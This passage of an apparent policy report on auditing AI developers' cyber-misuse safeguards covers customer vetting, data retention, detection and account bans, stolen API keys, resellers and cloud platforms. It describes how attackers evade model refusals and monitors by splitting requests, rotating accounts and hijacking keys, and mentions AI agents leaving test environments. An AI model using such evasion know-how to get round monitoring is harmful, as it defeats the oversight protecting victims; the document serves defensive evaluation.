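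Cloud accounts make it less clear who an approval covers. An organisation approved by Anthropic can link up to ten Amazon or Google accounts, each with its own administrators and settings, and can add more later without a new application. Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review of safety flags that Anthropic's programme normally requires, so Anthropic relaxes its safeguards there only for customers with an exemption from data retention, which means it doesn't keep their requests.

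### When the developer keeps no requests

The auditor needs a record of the customer's requests to compare an account's work with its application and to look for outside clients. Zero data retention removes that record, though the auditor can still check identities, user lists and withdrawal. Even with ordinary retention, OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for no more than 30 days, so monthly samples would work better than an annual audit, which would cover about 8% of the year's requests.

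Companies have good reasons to want zero retention, since their requests may contain medical records, bank data or privileged legal advice. They could generally have it until June 2026, when Anthropic began keeping requests to its Mythos-class models, including the public Fable versions, for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that espionage and data extortion may only become visible across many requests. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of reviewers may open flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. An outside auditor would need permission to join that group, though reading the log alone would be a useful way to check how often reviewers open conversations.

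Anthropic's verification programme also requires data retention, but customers with an exemption can use the programme without it. OpenAI approves customers for Daybreak and for zero data retention separately, and a customer can have both.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise. The customer can store the data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of it for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. Flags go directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee needs to look at them. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026, and its current programme rules still describe general availability as a future step.

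OpenAI's version is Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The system also looks for patterns across related requests without letting staff read them. The customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. Customers who want to appeal may choose to share the content. OpenAI already requires this system for projects that combine GPT-6 Cyber with zero retention.

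| | Who can read the requests | Who hears about a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retention at Anthropic | A few reviewers, normally after a flag | Anthropic |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | The customer |
| Private Safety Processing | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity |

Both systems should work well when the customer is honest and the misuse comes from a rogue employee or someone with a stolen key. They are much weaker when the customer itself is malicious. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as Anthropic describes them, a criminal front company would receive the warnings about its own conduct. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI would at least learn that something serious had happened, but would have to judge it without seeing the requests. OpenAI reserves the right to store and read a specific customer's flagged content when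 it investigates a severe risk, but it promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand, which gives a malicious customer time to stop.

A developer could reduce this problem by giving the highest approvals only to customers who let an auditor see the logs they hold. The auditor would also need a way to check that the logs are complete, for example by comparing the number of stored requests with the number billed.

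### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

In the best-documented failure of restricted access, people used Anthropic's Mythos Preview without having made a false application. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release, about two weeks earlier. Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter, who said the group had used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

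Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", meaning systems run by an outside supplier. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* reports that the company had found no evidence that the activity went beyond that environment or affected its own systems.

Anthropic did not dispute the access in its reply. The claim that the group did no hacking is less well supported, because it comes from an anonymous source who may have had reasons to downplay what happened. It is also unclear whether Anthropic had noticed the group before Bloomberg asked.

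An audit that starts from the list of approved customers can miss access like this. The forum users were not on the list, and every partner on it might have passed every check. The auditor should start with the model's usage records and trace each account to a person who had a right to use it, including staff at the developer's suppliers. The political dispute in June over a foreign entity's access to Mythos was a different problem, since it concerned who ought to have access.

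### Who is left out

Many defenders complain that the vetting favours big companies, especially American ones. In April, Helton described Mythos as available only to those "hand-selected by Anthropic". Individuals still can't apply for Red Team Access, Specialized Access or Daybreak Red. An independent researcher using GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue would have got answers to about one in fifty of OpenAI's advanced test requests, while a large company using GPT-5.6-Cyber with Red would have got answers to nearly all of them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

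The US government also has a say in who gets access, as it did in June over who regained Mythos. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with US officials. It also considers the applicant's legal environment and whether somebody could compel the applicant to hand over its access. A firm might therefore be rejected because of its country, whatever its own record. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region.

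Shutting out defenders weakens security. The Associated Press's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) quotes a letter from more than 100 security experts and executives who objected to the June export controls. They called it dangerous to remove the best defensive tools "without a good reason".

The developers accept part of this. OpenAI wrote in August that too many defenders still lacked access. Their main answer is to share the results of the models' work more widely than the models. OpenAI's partners can bring its models to customers who would never apply for access. Anthropic (2026) offers open-source projects free security scans and sends engineers to help defenders of critical infrastructure. It has also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that secure open-source software. Anthropic also points to Defense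 Access for individuals, and says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible at home and abroad.

This is a good answer for a volunteer who maintains a program and wants its flaws fixed, but it does little for a freelance researcher whose skill is looking where the automated scan doesn't. Excluding individuals from the highest access is easier to defend, since a company can offer supervision and controlled devices that a freelancer may not have. But a certified tester willing to work under an established firm's supervision could meet much of that concern, and the developers could create a way for such testers to get access.

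The effect of nationality on decisions is harder to measure. Approval rates by country would help, though they could mislead if applicants from some countries sent weaker evidence. The auditor could extend the controlled applications to genuine firms and submit equally strong ones from firms in, say, the United States, Brazil and Kenya. If the developer approved only the American firm, it would have to name the risk that justified the difference.

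## Checking whether misuse is noticed and accounts are stopped

Someone who gets past customer vetting and the filters that screen each request can keep misusing the model until the developer notices. Developers therefore also search past conversations for misuse and close the accounts responsible. Anthropic listed this search among the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 when it brought the model back. To check how well this works, an evaluator needs to know what share of attackers the developer catches and how much they accomplish before being caught.

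### From a stored conversation to a ban

A classifier that checks requests in real time may miss an attack in which a customer's agent spends a night mapping the network of a company that never agreed to a test. It has to assess each request almost instantly, and each step may look like routine administration. The next morning, a slower and more capable classifier can analyze the whole night's work and flag the most suspicious conversations for human reviewers. The reviewers can look up the target, compare the work with what the customer said it would do, and check the customer's network addresses against those of known criminals. If they conclude that it was an attack, they look for other accounts that the same people control and ban them all. Most of this is impossible under zero data retention, because the developer doesn't keep the conversations.

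Linking accounts can expose an attack that would not be visible from any single account. For the malware group whose requests looked like ordinary programming, OpenAI found that each account was used for one kind of task, such as setting up a private network or converting a browser extension. Many of the accounts were active in the same narrow periods. In another case, the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. A classifier that reads only the text of a request would miss both clues.

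A developer can miss an attacker at any stage. Suppose the slower classifier flags 80% of malicious accounts, reviewers examine 70% of those, and they judge 90% of the accounts they examine correctly. The developer then bans only about half of the attackers (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.50), even though each stage misses at most 30% of the accounts that reach it. An evaluator should ask for the count at each stage, including the number of flagged conversations that nobody has read.

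### Attacks made of harmless-looking requests

Attackers can split their work into small questions, each of which an honest user might ask. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works. In the experiment, the attacker has a strong model that refuses dangerous questions and a weak model that answers anything but knows too little. The attacker has the strong model answer the small questions and the weak one combine the answers.

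The experiment needed questions that were too hard for the weak model and that the strong models would refuse. Existing test sets were unsuitable because two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of the questions in one leading set. Brown and colleagues generated 4,800 candidate questions and filtered them for difficulty, refusals and agreement on the right answer. This left 50 multiple-choice biology questions and some on cybersecurity. The results below come from the biology questions.

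| Model | Correct when asked directly | Correct with the best ordinary jailbreak | Correct with the question split up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting questions into smaller ones helped most against GPT-5, which was the best at refusing the original questions but answered 48.3% of the smaller ones. Against Gemini, an ordinary jailbreak worked slightly better than splitting. If this pattern holds more widely, attackers will spread their work out more as filters improve, and monitoring will matter more.

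The numbers probably don't carry over directly to hacking, because an intruder needs code that runs, while a guess on a multiple-choice question is sometimes right. But an intrusion already consists of many small technical steps, so it may be easier to split than a biology question.

Brown and colleagues also tested ways to detect the attack, scoring each detector by the probability that it ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard, reading one request at a time, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on split-up requests. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

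The team next judged users instead of individual requests. A detector that read each user's most recent requests together did well when about half of them were harmful. It failed when harmful requests were rare, because they dropped out of its limited memory. The team then built a detector that keeps each user's 30 most suspicious requests, however old, and judges them as a group. This improved the larger model, Llama 3 70B, from 0.71 to 0.86, but the trained Llama Guard only from 0.76 to 0.79. The method adds little overhead, since it stores a short list and makes one more call to a classifier. But a user who sent enough harmless requests could still drive up false alarms in every detector the team tried.

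The experiment used simulated users, and the method assumes that the developer can trace all of a person's requests to one account. An attacker who spreads the requests over twenty accounts leaves only a few in each, and these look fairly innocent.

### How much protection a ban gives

A simple hypothetical shows how much the number of accounts matters. Suppose an attacker keeps asking for one forbidden answer. The safeguards block each try with probability *b*, and each block leads to a ban with probability *d*. On any try, the attacker either succeeds, loses the account, or gets blocked and is back at the start. The chance *s* of succeeding before a ban is therefore

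s = (1 − b) + b(1 − d)s

which gives

s = (1 − b) / ((1 − b) + b·d)

If the safeguards block 99% of attempts and 5% of blocks lead to a ban, an account that keeps trying has about a 17% chance, *s*, of getting an attempt through before it is banned. That chance falls to about 2% if half of all blocks lead to a ban. With *n* independent accounts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*.

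| Accounts | Success if 5% of blocks lead to a ban | Success if 50% of blocks lead to a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 2% |
| 5 | 60% | 10% |
| 20 | 97% | 33% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 86% |

A strict policy that bans accounts ten times as readily as a lax one is much more effective against an attacker with one account, but only slightly more effective against an attacker with a hundred. For an even chance of success, the attacker needs about 4 accounts under the lax policy and about 35 under the strict one. Getting 35 accounts is easy if each takes only a new email address but hard if each requires a different person's identity documents, so bans need identity checks to have much effect on a persistent attacker.

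Attackers replace their accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who automate sign-ups, use free trials to subsidize their operations, and run programs that switch from one account to the next. Identity checks can also fail. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal group whose bots passed automated identity checks on exchanges and marketplaces and saved the verified accounts for later. An AI developer that relies on similar checks should expect similar attempts.

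The calculation makes several assumptions that are wrong in practice:

- It gives every try the same chance. An attacker who learns from refusals does better than this.
- It assumes that bans are immediate. Any delay gives the attacker extra tries.
- It treats accounts as independent. If the developer links them, one ban may close all twenty.
- Only blocked requests lead to bans. A jailbreak that the classifiers never notice would never cost the attacker an account, unless somebody also reviews the conversations that the classifiers allowed.

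An intrusion also takes more than one forbidden answer. On average, an account produces (1 − b)/(b·d) of them before its ban, which is about 0.2 under the lax policy and 0.02 under the strict one. Twenty accounts would produce about 4 answers under the lax policy and 0.4 under the strict one. The four answers are much more useful to an attacker who can carry the work over from one account to the next. Anthropic found a Chinese-speaking group that saved its target lists, stolen credentials and instructions between sessions. If a group like this keeps copies on its own machines, it loses very little progress when an account is banned.

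### The attackers that developers have caught

Anthropic has published the most detail about intrusions. In November 2025, it disrupted an espionage campaign that had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. According to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Claude explored the networks, exploited a flaw and collected data largely on its own, while people controlled the most important decisions, such as the final removal of the data.

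They gave this group the maximum risk score of 100. But it used only 30 of the attack techniques in the standard catalogue, and several low-risk accounts used more. A monitor that only counted suspicious techniques would have ranked the group alongside dozens of medium-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic is now developing ways to detect the long chains of independent action that distinguished the group.

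In September 2026, Anthropic described further groups it had stopped since December 2025.

| Who Anthropic caught | How far they got |
|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Targeted more than 20 organisations, took mail from at least eight, and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African authority |
| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Took more than a terabyte of data from one company and reached the data of about 200 customers of another |
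| Chinese-speaking group that included two students | Targeted about 50 organisations, took personal data from an education company and a government agency, and got into a retailer's live systems |
| French-speaking activist working alone | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets |

These cases are evidence that Anthropic finds and bans serious attackers, but often only after they had done great harm. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen access key for about three weeks, and the activist used stolen keys for a month. In one of the ShinyHunters break-ins, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours, so a ban that takes weeks can come after many such break-ins.

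Anthropic says little about what Claude refused during these intrusions or how it first learned of them. It says more about propaganda campaigns in the same publication, where it credits an outside research group with the tip that exposed a Russian operation. Knowing who first noticed each intrusion would help an evaluator a lot, because a developer that learns of most attacks from victims or the police has weak monitoring, even if it then bans the accounts quickly.

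The intruders used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on the Fable and Mythos models. Perhaps the stronger safeguards on those models worked, but Anthropic would also have found nothing if the attackers had hidden their activity better. Fable 5 had also been public for only about two months by the end of August.

OpenAI's cases from October 2025 include more detail about refusals and less about harm. A Russian-speaking operator with several accounts was developing malware. ChatGPT refused direct requests for exploits and for programs that record keystrokes, but wrote components that the operator probably assembled into malware. Two other clusters of accounts, one run by Korean speakers and one by Chinese speakers, overlapped with groups that outside security companies had described. It is unclear whether OpenAI or those companies noticed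 them first.

OpenAI banned all three sets of accounts and shared its findings with partners. It couldn't verify what the users did outside ChatGPT, so these cases don't show whether the bans came before or after any break-in. OpenAI did check whether its models had written malware used in the Korean-speaking group's known campaigns, and found no evidence that they had.

Google can sometimes see both the accounts that use its models and the break-ins that result, because its subsidiary Mandiant investigates break-ins for victims. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported an exploit for a previously unknown flaw that criminals planned to use against many targets at once. It had high confidence that an AI model had helped to find and exploit the flaw, but it did not believe the model was Gemini. Google told the maker of the vulnerable software and may have prevented the attack.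 If Google is right about the model, either nobody was monitoring it or its developer failed to stop the misuse. Google found the exploit by watching the attackers rather than the model's accounts.

Google also disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTSPY, Android malware that used Gemini to operate infected phones. The malware's operators could replace its Gemini access key remotely, so revoking one key would not have stopped it for long.

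### What attackers' own logs show

All the cases above, except Google's account of the exploit, come from companies that decide what to publish about their own products. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, found another kind of evidence and published its analysis in August 2026. AI coding tools leave records of users' requests on their own machines, and some attackers had exposed these records online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). The records came from tools including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini.

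Talos concluded that the models' safeguards gave little protection. Most attackers got help without any sophisticated technique, often just by claiming a permission that nobody checked. Refusals did occur, but they tended to come late or to have little effect:

- A beginner was building software to flood websites with traffic. The model objected repeatedly, but only after it had delivered the basic tool. The beginner already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs.
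- A Spanish-speaking attacker met a refusal, switched to a model without safeguards, and later extracted a database with more than 1,300 users.
- A Portuguese-speaking tester, who may have had permission for some of the work, got a refusal for an exploit against a live website. In other conversations the model helped with password attacks. One of them tried about 1.9 million passwords without success.

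In another case, a French-speaking attacker had a list of 9,180 machines and collected data from 54 systems, about 0.6% of the list. Talos recovered the attacker's tools and instructions but no logs of conversations with the model, so nobody knows whether the model refused anything.

OpenAI had written in 2025 that its models consistently refused outright malicious requests. Talos's findings are compatible with this, because an attacker does not need to make an outright malicious request if a more innocent-sounding one works.

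Talos describes no account bans, but this is weak evidence that there were none, since a log may stop when the developer closes the account. The sample is also biased in the opposite direction from the developers' cases, because it includes only people careless enough to leave their records in public and so misses careful attackers. Talos could not always tell whether someone was a criminal or a hired tester, and at least one user seemed to be a legitimate researcher.

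The logs could still help to measure detection. Talos could ask the developer whether it had already banned each account in them, and when. If the developer had banned 12 of 40 malicious accounts before Talos got in touch, its detection rate for this group would be 30%. The sample would be small and unusual, but the developer would not have chosen it.

### Why the published cases give no detection rate

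Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The number of bans doesn't show what share of malicious accounts Anthropic caught, because that also depends on how many there were. If there were 900, Anthropic banned about 92% of them, but if there were 9,000, it banned only about 9%.

The 832 accounts are also only some of those Anthropic banned. Guru and colleagues chose them because Anthropic knew enough about their activity to classify the techniques used. An account that Anthropic closed after three requests would rarely have left enough detail, so the sample probably includes too many attackers who lasted a long time, which may make Anthropic's monitoring look slower than it is.

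Trends in such data are hard to interpret for a similar reason. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers were using Claude more often for work inside networks they had already entered, but they acknowledge better detection may have contributed to the rise. A developer may well report more serious misuse after improving its monitoring, and will report none if it stops looking.

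Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and calls them the most notable and novel it has found. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) has eight case studies, mostly of scams and influence operations and none of intrusion. OpenAI may have found no intrusions worth reporting, or it may have withheld them to protect an investigation.

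National statistics can't fill this gap. Suppose the number of newly recorded software vulnerabilities rose from 50,000 one year to 100,000 the next, while the share that attackers exploit stayed at 1%.

The steady share would not show that a developer's safeguards work, nor would the doubling of exploited flaws from 500 to 1,000 show that they had failed. The total rises when defenders use AI to find and report flaws, which is what developers want them to do. It also doesn't show which model an attacker used, if any, or how many victims each exploited flaw had. Many intrusions don't involve a software flaw, so these figures omit them. Most of the ShinyHunters break-ins, for example, began with stolen credentials, so a developer could prevent any number of those without changing the figures.

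### Planting misuse to measure detection

An evaluator could learn more by staging misuse and seeing whether the developer notices. Authorised testers would open accounts, behave like attackers for several weeks, and record when each account gets a warning or a ban. Because the evaluator knows how many test accounts there are, they can calculate a detection rate, which they can't do from threat reports.

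The developer has to agree to the test in writing. A few senior people would know about it, but the staff who review suspicious accounts would not. The testers would attack only networks they own, built to look like those of real companies. The networks need strict isolation, since AI agents have left their test environments before and reached real systems. One of the senior people should be ready to stop the developer from reporting a test account to the police.

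The planted accounts should differ in the ways that real attackers do. Some testers would ask openly for forbidden help, while others would spread the work over many sessions or several accounts. Some accounts should be new, and others should have months of ordinary use. The evaluator also needs a comparison group of penetration testers doing permitted work. Otherwise a developer could score perfectly by banning everyone who mentions hacking.

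Suppose the evaluator plants 60 malicious accounts and the developer bans 45 of them within 30 days. The detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 62% to 85%. The evaluator should publish separate rates for open and spread-out attacks, because a combined rate could look high even if the developer missed every spread-out attack.

The time to a ban matters as much as the ban rate. The 15 accounts that were not banned should count as "more than 30 days", since leaving them out would make the developer look faster than it was. It would also help to record how many testers reached their goal before the ban. A ban after nine hours would stop a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra on the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy range, which took 15.4 hours, but would come too late to stop the three-hour takeover that Anthropic described.

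After each ban, the tester should try to open another account, first with the same identity and payment details and then with new ones. This measures how many accounts one person can get, which is the number that mattered most in the ban calculation.

The developer could also use the measured detection rate to estimate how many real attackers it misses. If it banned 900 real attackers in a year and its detection rate is 75%, there were about 1,200 in total, and it missed about 300. The confidence interval for the total is roughly 1,060 to 1,450. This assumes that real attackers are as easy to catch as the testers. Many are probably harder to catch, because they have had years of practice at hiding and lose more if they fail, so 300 is probably a low estimate.

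A developer may worry that publishing the results would show attackers where its monitoring is weak. It could publish the overall rates and how long bans took, and give the details of each missed attack only to the people who must fix the problem. The evaluator should then repeat the test with new accounts and different attacks, since reviewers who have just studied the old ones will easily recognise them.

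## Checking access through stolen keys, resellers and cloud platforms

Banning an account stops an attacker only if the attacker depends on that account. Programs call a model with an API key, a kind of password that identifies the customer who pays for the requests. Anyone who copies the key can send requests that appear to come from that customer, which the developer may have vetted months ago.

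Classifiers still work on requests made with stolen keys, because they examine the text rather than the sender. Identity checks don't work on these requests, and a ban cuts off the victim while the thief moves on to another key. If the key belongs to a customer with trusted access, the thief may also get that customer's reduced restrictions.

| Route to the model | What the developer sees | Who could notice | Control that applies |
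|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen API key | Requests from a genuine customer | The customer, from the bill or unfamiliar network addresses | Short-lived keys, address allowlists |
| Hijacked company deployment | Requests from the company's own server, or nothing if the company runs an open-weight model | The company or its cloud provider | A login on the server, spending caps |
| Resold or shared account | Many people's requests mixed together in one account | The developer, from the volume and variety of requests | Bans on resellers, usage limits |
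| App built on the model | Requests from the app's maker | The app's maker | A separate record for each of the app's users |
| Cloud platform | Whatever the platform and the customer's settings let through | The cloud provider and the customer | Linked accounts, data sharing |

### Stolen keys and unexpected bills

Security researchers call hijacking somebody else's model access "LLMjacking". Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes cases investigated by Mandiant in which victims received fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026), the intruders in several of these cases switched on AI services that the victim had never used. A company that doesn't use such services probably has nobody watching its AI spending.

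Some victims lost over $100,000 in a day. In one case, the thieves made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours. A customer who checks the bill daily would notice theft on this scale, but a careful intruder needs to steal far less. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy costs $168, which is less than 0.2% of a $100,000 monthly AI bill. Billing alerts are therefore much better at detecting people who resell stolen access than at detecting a single attacker who uses it quietly.

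Resellers pool stolen keys behind one gateway and sell subscriptions to it. Sugue reports that one service charged about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models and left a victim with almost $1 million in costs.

Google found that average underground prices for AI accounts more than doubled in 2026, according to SecurityBrief. Better security could raise prices by making stolen accounts scarcer, but Google also saw demand rise sharply, so a developer can't cite the higher prices as evidence that its controls work.

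### The agent that Symantec caught

In summer 2026 the security company Symantec ran a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. Attackers mistook it for a real model and sent it the complete instructions for an AI agent, as Markovic reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). The agent was meant to use other people's models to plan and carry out intrusions, taking up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. The owner of each model would pay for the computing, and the attackers would stay anonymous and avoid account bans.

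Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of network addresses. Most of the requests only looked for usable models, tried stolen keys or searched for exposed settings, and one attacker can use many addresses, so these totals don't measure the number of attackers or break-ins. The decoy didn't carry out the instructions it received, so the finding is good evidence of what the attackers wanted to do but not of how often they had succeeded. The instructions included a jailbreak for commercial models, but the decoy can't show whether the jailbreak would have worked.

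Zenity Labs saw similar attempts between March and May 2026, when three operators tried to run offensive tools on its decoys. Two of the three used software for autonomous penetration testing. Sysdig, another security company, recorded a case in June. It cites a count of roughly 175,000 publicly reachable servers in more than 130 countries running Ollama, a program for hosting open-weight models. An attacker could try any of these servers, but many may run models too weak to be of much use for hacking.

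Whether the developer can notice a hijacking depends on what the exposed server does. Some servers are gateways that forward requests to a company's paid account, so the developer of the paid model would see the hijacker's requests, though under the victim's name. TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* describes attackers who probed for such gateways on decoys run by the security company GreyNoise. If the server hosts its own copy of a model, the developer sees nothing. SiliconANGLE reports that Google suspects a China-linked group of running open-weight models inside hijacked cloud accounts, where only the victim or the cloud provider could have noticed.

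### Microsoft's case against sellers of stolen access

The best-known legal action against this trade is Microsoft's. In July 2024, the company discovered that someone was using keys stolen from paying customers of Azure OpenAI, its cloud service for OpenAI's models, according to Paganini (2025). In December, it asked a federal court in Virginia to let it seize the infrastructure of ten unnamed people it accused of selling access with those keys, CyberScoop reports.

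The court unsealed the case in January 2025. Microsoft then amended its complaint to name four defendants. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says the company had also identified others. Microsoft withheld the names of two people in Illinois and Florida, according to The Record.

The buyers in this case made sexual images, including of celebrities, so the case is not evidence about intrusion. But the same stolen key could give a hacker access, and the case shows how slow the legal remedy is. Microsoft ran the cloud service and had its own investigators, yet it took about five months to sue after the discovery. Its complaint also describes a relay that apparently used stolen keys for Google's cloud. A seller who uses several clouds can stay in business after losing all the keys from one of them, and no single provider sees all of the seller's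 traffic.

### What unofficial resellers sell

Some resellers don't steal access, and many serve people who live in countries where the developer doesn't offer its models or who can't pay the official price. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services shadow APIs. The team started from papers with published code at two leading conferences and found 92 projects that called language models, 21 of which used at least one shadow API. By searching for other code that used the same services, the team eventually found 17 services and 187 papers that relied on them.

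Individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 resellers, and only one had a valid company registration. Four had closed by the time the team finished writing. Customers of an authorised distributor generally have their own keys, but these resellers used the reseller's key for every customer. The developer therefore sees the reseller's account and has no direct way to tell a graduate student's requests from a criminal's. A monitor that collects the most suspicious requests from each account, like the one Brown and colleagues built, might flag the reseller but couldn't identify the customer responsible.

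Zhang and colleagues also tested whether customers got the model they paid for. They compared answers from 24 model connections at three of the services with the response patterns of known models. Eleven connections failed the check, and three more differed substantially from the official model. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers.

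The team cautions that a fingerprint match shows only which model probably answered, and that the results cover just three services, chosen partly for their popularity. In the team's safety tests, some reseller connections gave less harmful answers than the official model, while others scored nearly twice as high for harmfulness. An evaluator who bought access through a reseller might therefore report a jailbreak of a model that never received the request. Attackers' own logs can mislead in the same way, because an attacker who thinks they are using Claude may be using a cheaper model.

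Closing these services would also hurt people who mean no harm. Zhang and colleagues say they do not treat using a shadow API as misconduct in itself. A developer could reduce demand for these services by offering legitimate access in more countries, though some country restrictions exist for legal or security reasons.

### Apps built on a model

A company that builds a product on a model sends all its users' requests through its own account. Most of these companies are honest, but ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports Google's finding that Xantharox, a toolkit criminals advertised as custom-made offensive AI, ran on public models such as Gemini. Banning the seller's account might stop all the toolkit's users at once, but only until the seller finds another key. Google says that stolen keys support this kind of business.

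When an app's maker is honest but one of its users is malicious, the AI developer has to decide whether to ban the whole app. The developer could avoid this choice by requiring the maker to attach a fixed pseudonym to each user's requests. It could then detect a pattern of misuse and ask the maker to close that user's account, without learning the user's name. This depends on the maker checking who its users are, since otherwise a banned user will come back under a new pseudonym.

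The developers are more cautious with their less restricted access. Anthropic does not yet accept applications to use it in customer-facing products, even those in which customers can't give the model instructions. OpenAI tells organisations that serve outside customers to keep Daybreak in separate, internal projects. An auditor can check whether an organisation does this by sending its public app a request that only Daybreak should answer.

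### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves used Binance's internal AI tool to help steal about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange. According to Binance's account, which Constantin summarises in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026), the attack began in June, when an engineer downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September they used a fake job interview to infect a second engineer's computer. On 20 October they used that computer and the AI tool to take over the systems of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets. They carried out the theft nine days later with stolen credentials.

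The attackers didn't need an account with an AI developer to use Binance's internal AI tool. If the tool ran on a commercial model, the model's developer would have seen requests from Binance, and a ban would have applied to Binance. Checking whether each action had permission might have helped, as might tighter limits on what the tool could reach, but Binance would have had to set up those safeguards. Binance also made the repairs, rebuilding systems and cancelling the affected engineers' credentials, according to Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*.

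People disagree about how much AI mattered. Security experts told Bloomberg that the attackers may have used AI models to research targets and deceive employees, pointing to the precision of recent thefts. Constantin's *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (2026) notes, despite its headline, that nobody has confirmed this. (The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.)

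Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the other steps were all conventional and that "none of it required a model." Segal thinks the new thing is that the victim had AI.

The two views are compatible, since an attacker can use a model for work that doesn't require one. Segal's point is better supported because it rests on the steps Binance described. The experts infer the use of AI from how good the attack was, but skilled people can also be precise. To count the theft as a failure of a developer's usage restrictions, an evaluator would need evidence that the attackers used that developer's model and that the restrictions should have stopped them.

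### How enforcement differs between cloud platforms

Many companies use a model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft instead of buying it from the developer. The means of enforcing the usage policy differ between platforms, even though the policy itself may be identical. As of October 2026, Anthropic's instructions for customers with less restricted cyber access show some of these differences.

| Where the customer uses Claude | Where the approval applies | Special condition |
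|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Linked accounts where an administrator turns it on | Only for customers with a data retention exemption, because Bedrock lacks human review of automated flags |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Every workspace | The customer must link the Amazon account |
| Google Cloud Agent Platform | Linked projects where an administrator turns it on | The customer must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location |
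| Microsoft Foundry | Every workspace | The customer must link the Microsoft subscription |
| Coding tools and other outside apps | Linked profiles where an administrator turns it on | Anthropic's highest tier is not available |

The lack of human review on Bedrock matters because most automated alarms can be false when attacks are rare. If nobody can read the flagged conversations, the developer must either act on alarms that are mostly false or ignore some that are correct. Anthropic's condition for Bedrock limits who can misuse the access, but if one of the exempted customers loses a key, Anthropic has no stored requests to examine.

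The weak point on Google's platform is the data-sharing setting, which a company has to turn on separately in each location where it uses Claude. An auditor should turn it off in one location and send a harmless request through that location that the model should answer only for vetted customers. If the model answers, a customer can get the reduced restrictions without the monitoring that is supposed to go with them.

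OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red each have their own model name on Bedrock, so any log that records the model also shows which requests had fewer restrictions. Identifying those requests is harder on OpenAI's own service, where the customer turns Daybreak on for a request with a separate setting and the auditor needs a log that includes it.

Automatic coverage of every workspace, as on Foundry, is convenient but gives a thief more places to look for a usable key. The auditor should count the people and programs in each linked account that can reach the model, and compare that count with the number the customer says need access.

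### What key and login controls stop

Developers and customers can make stolen access harder to use, though each control has a fairly specific weakness.

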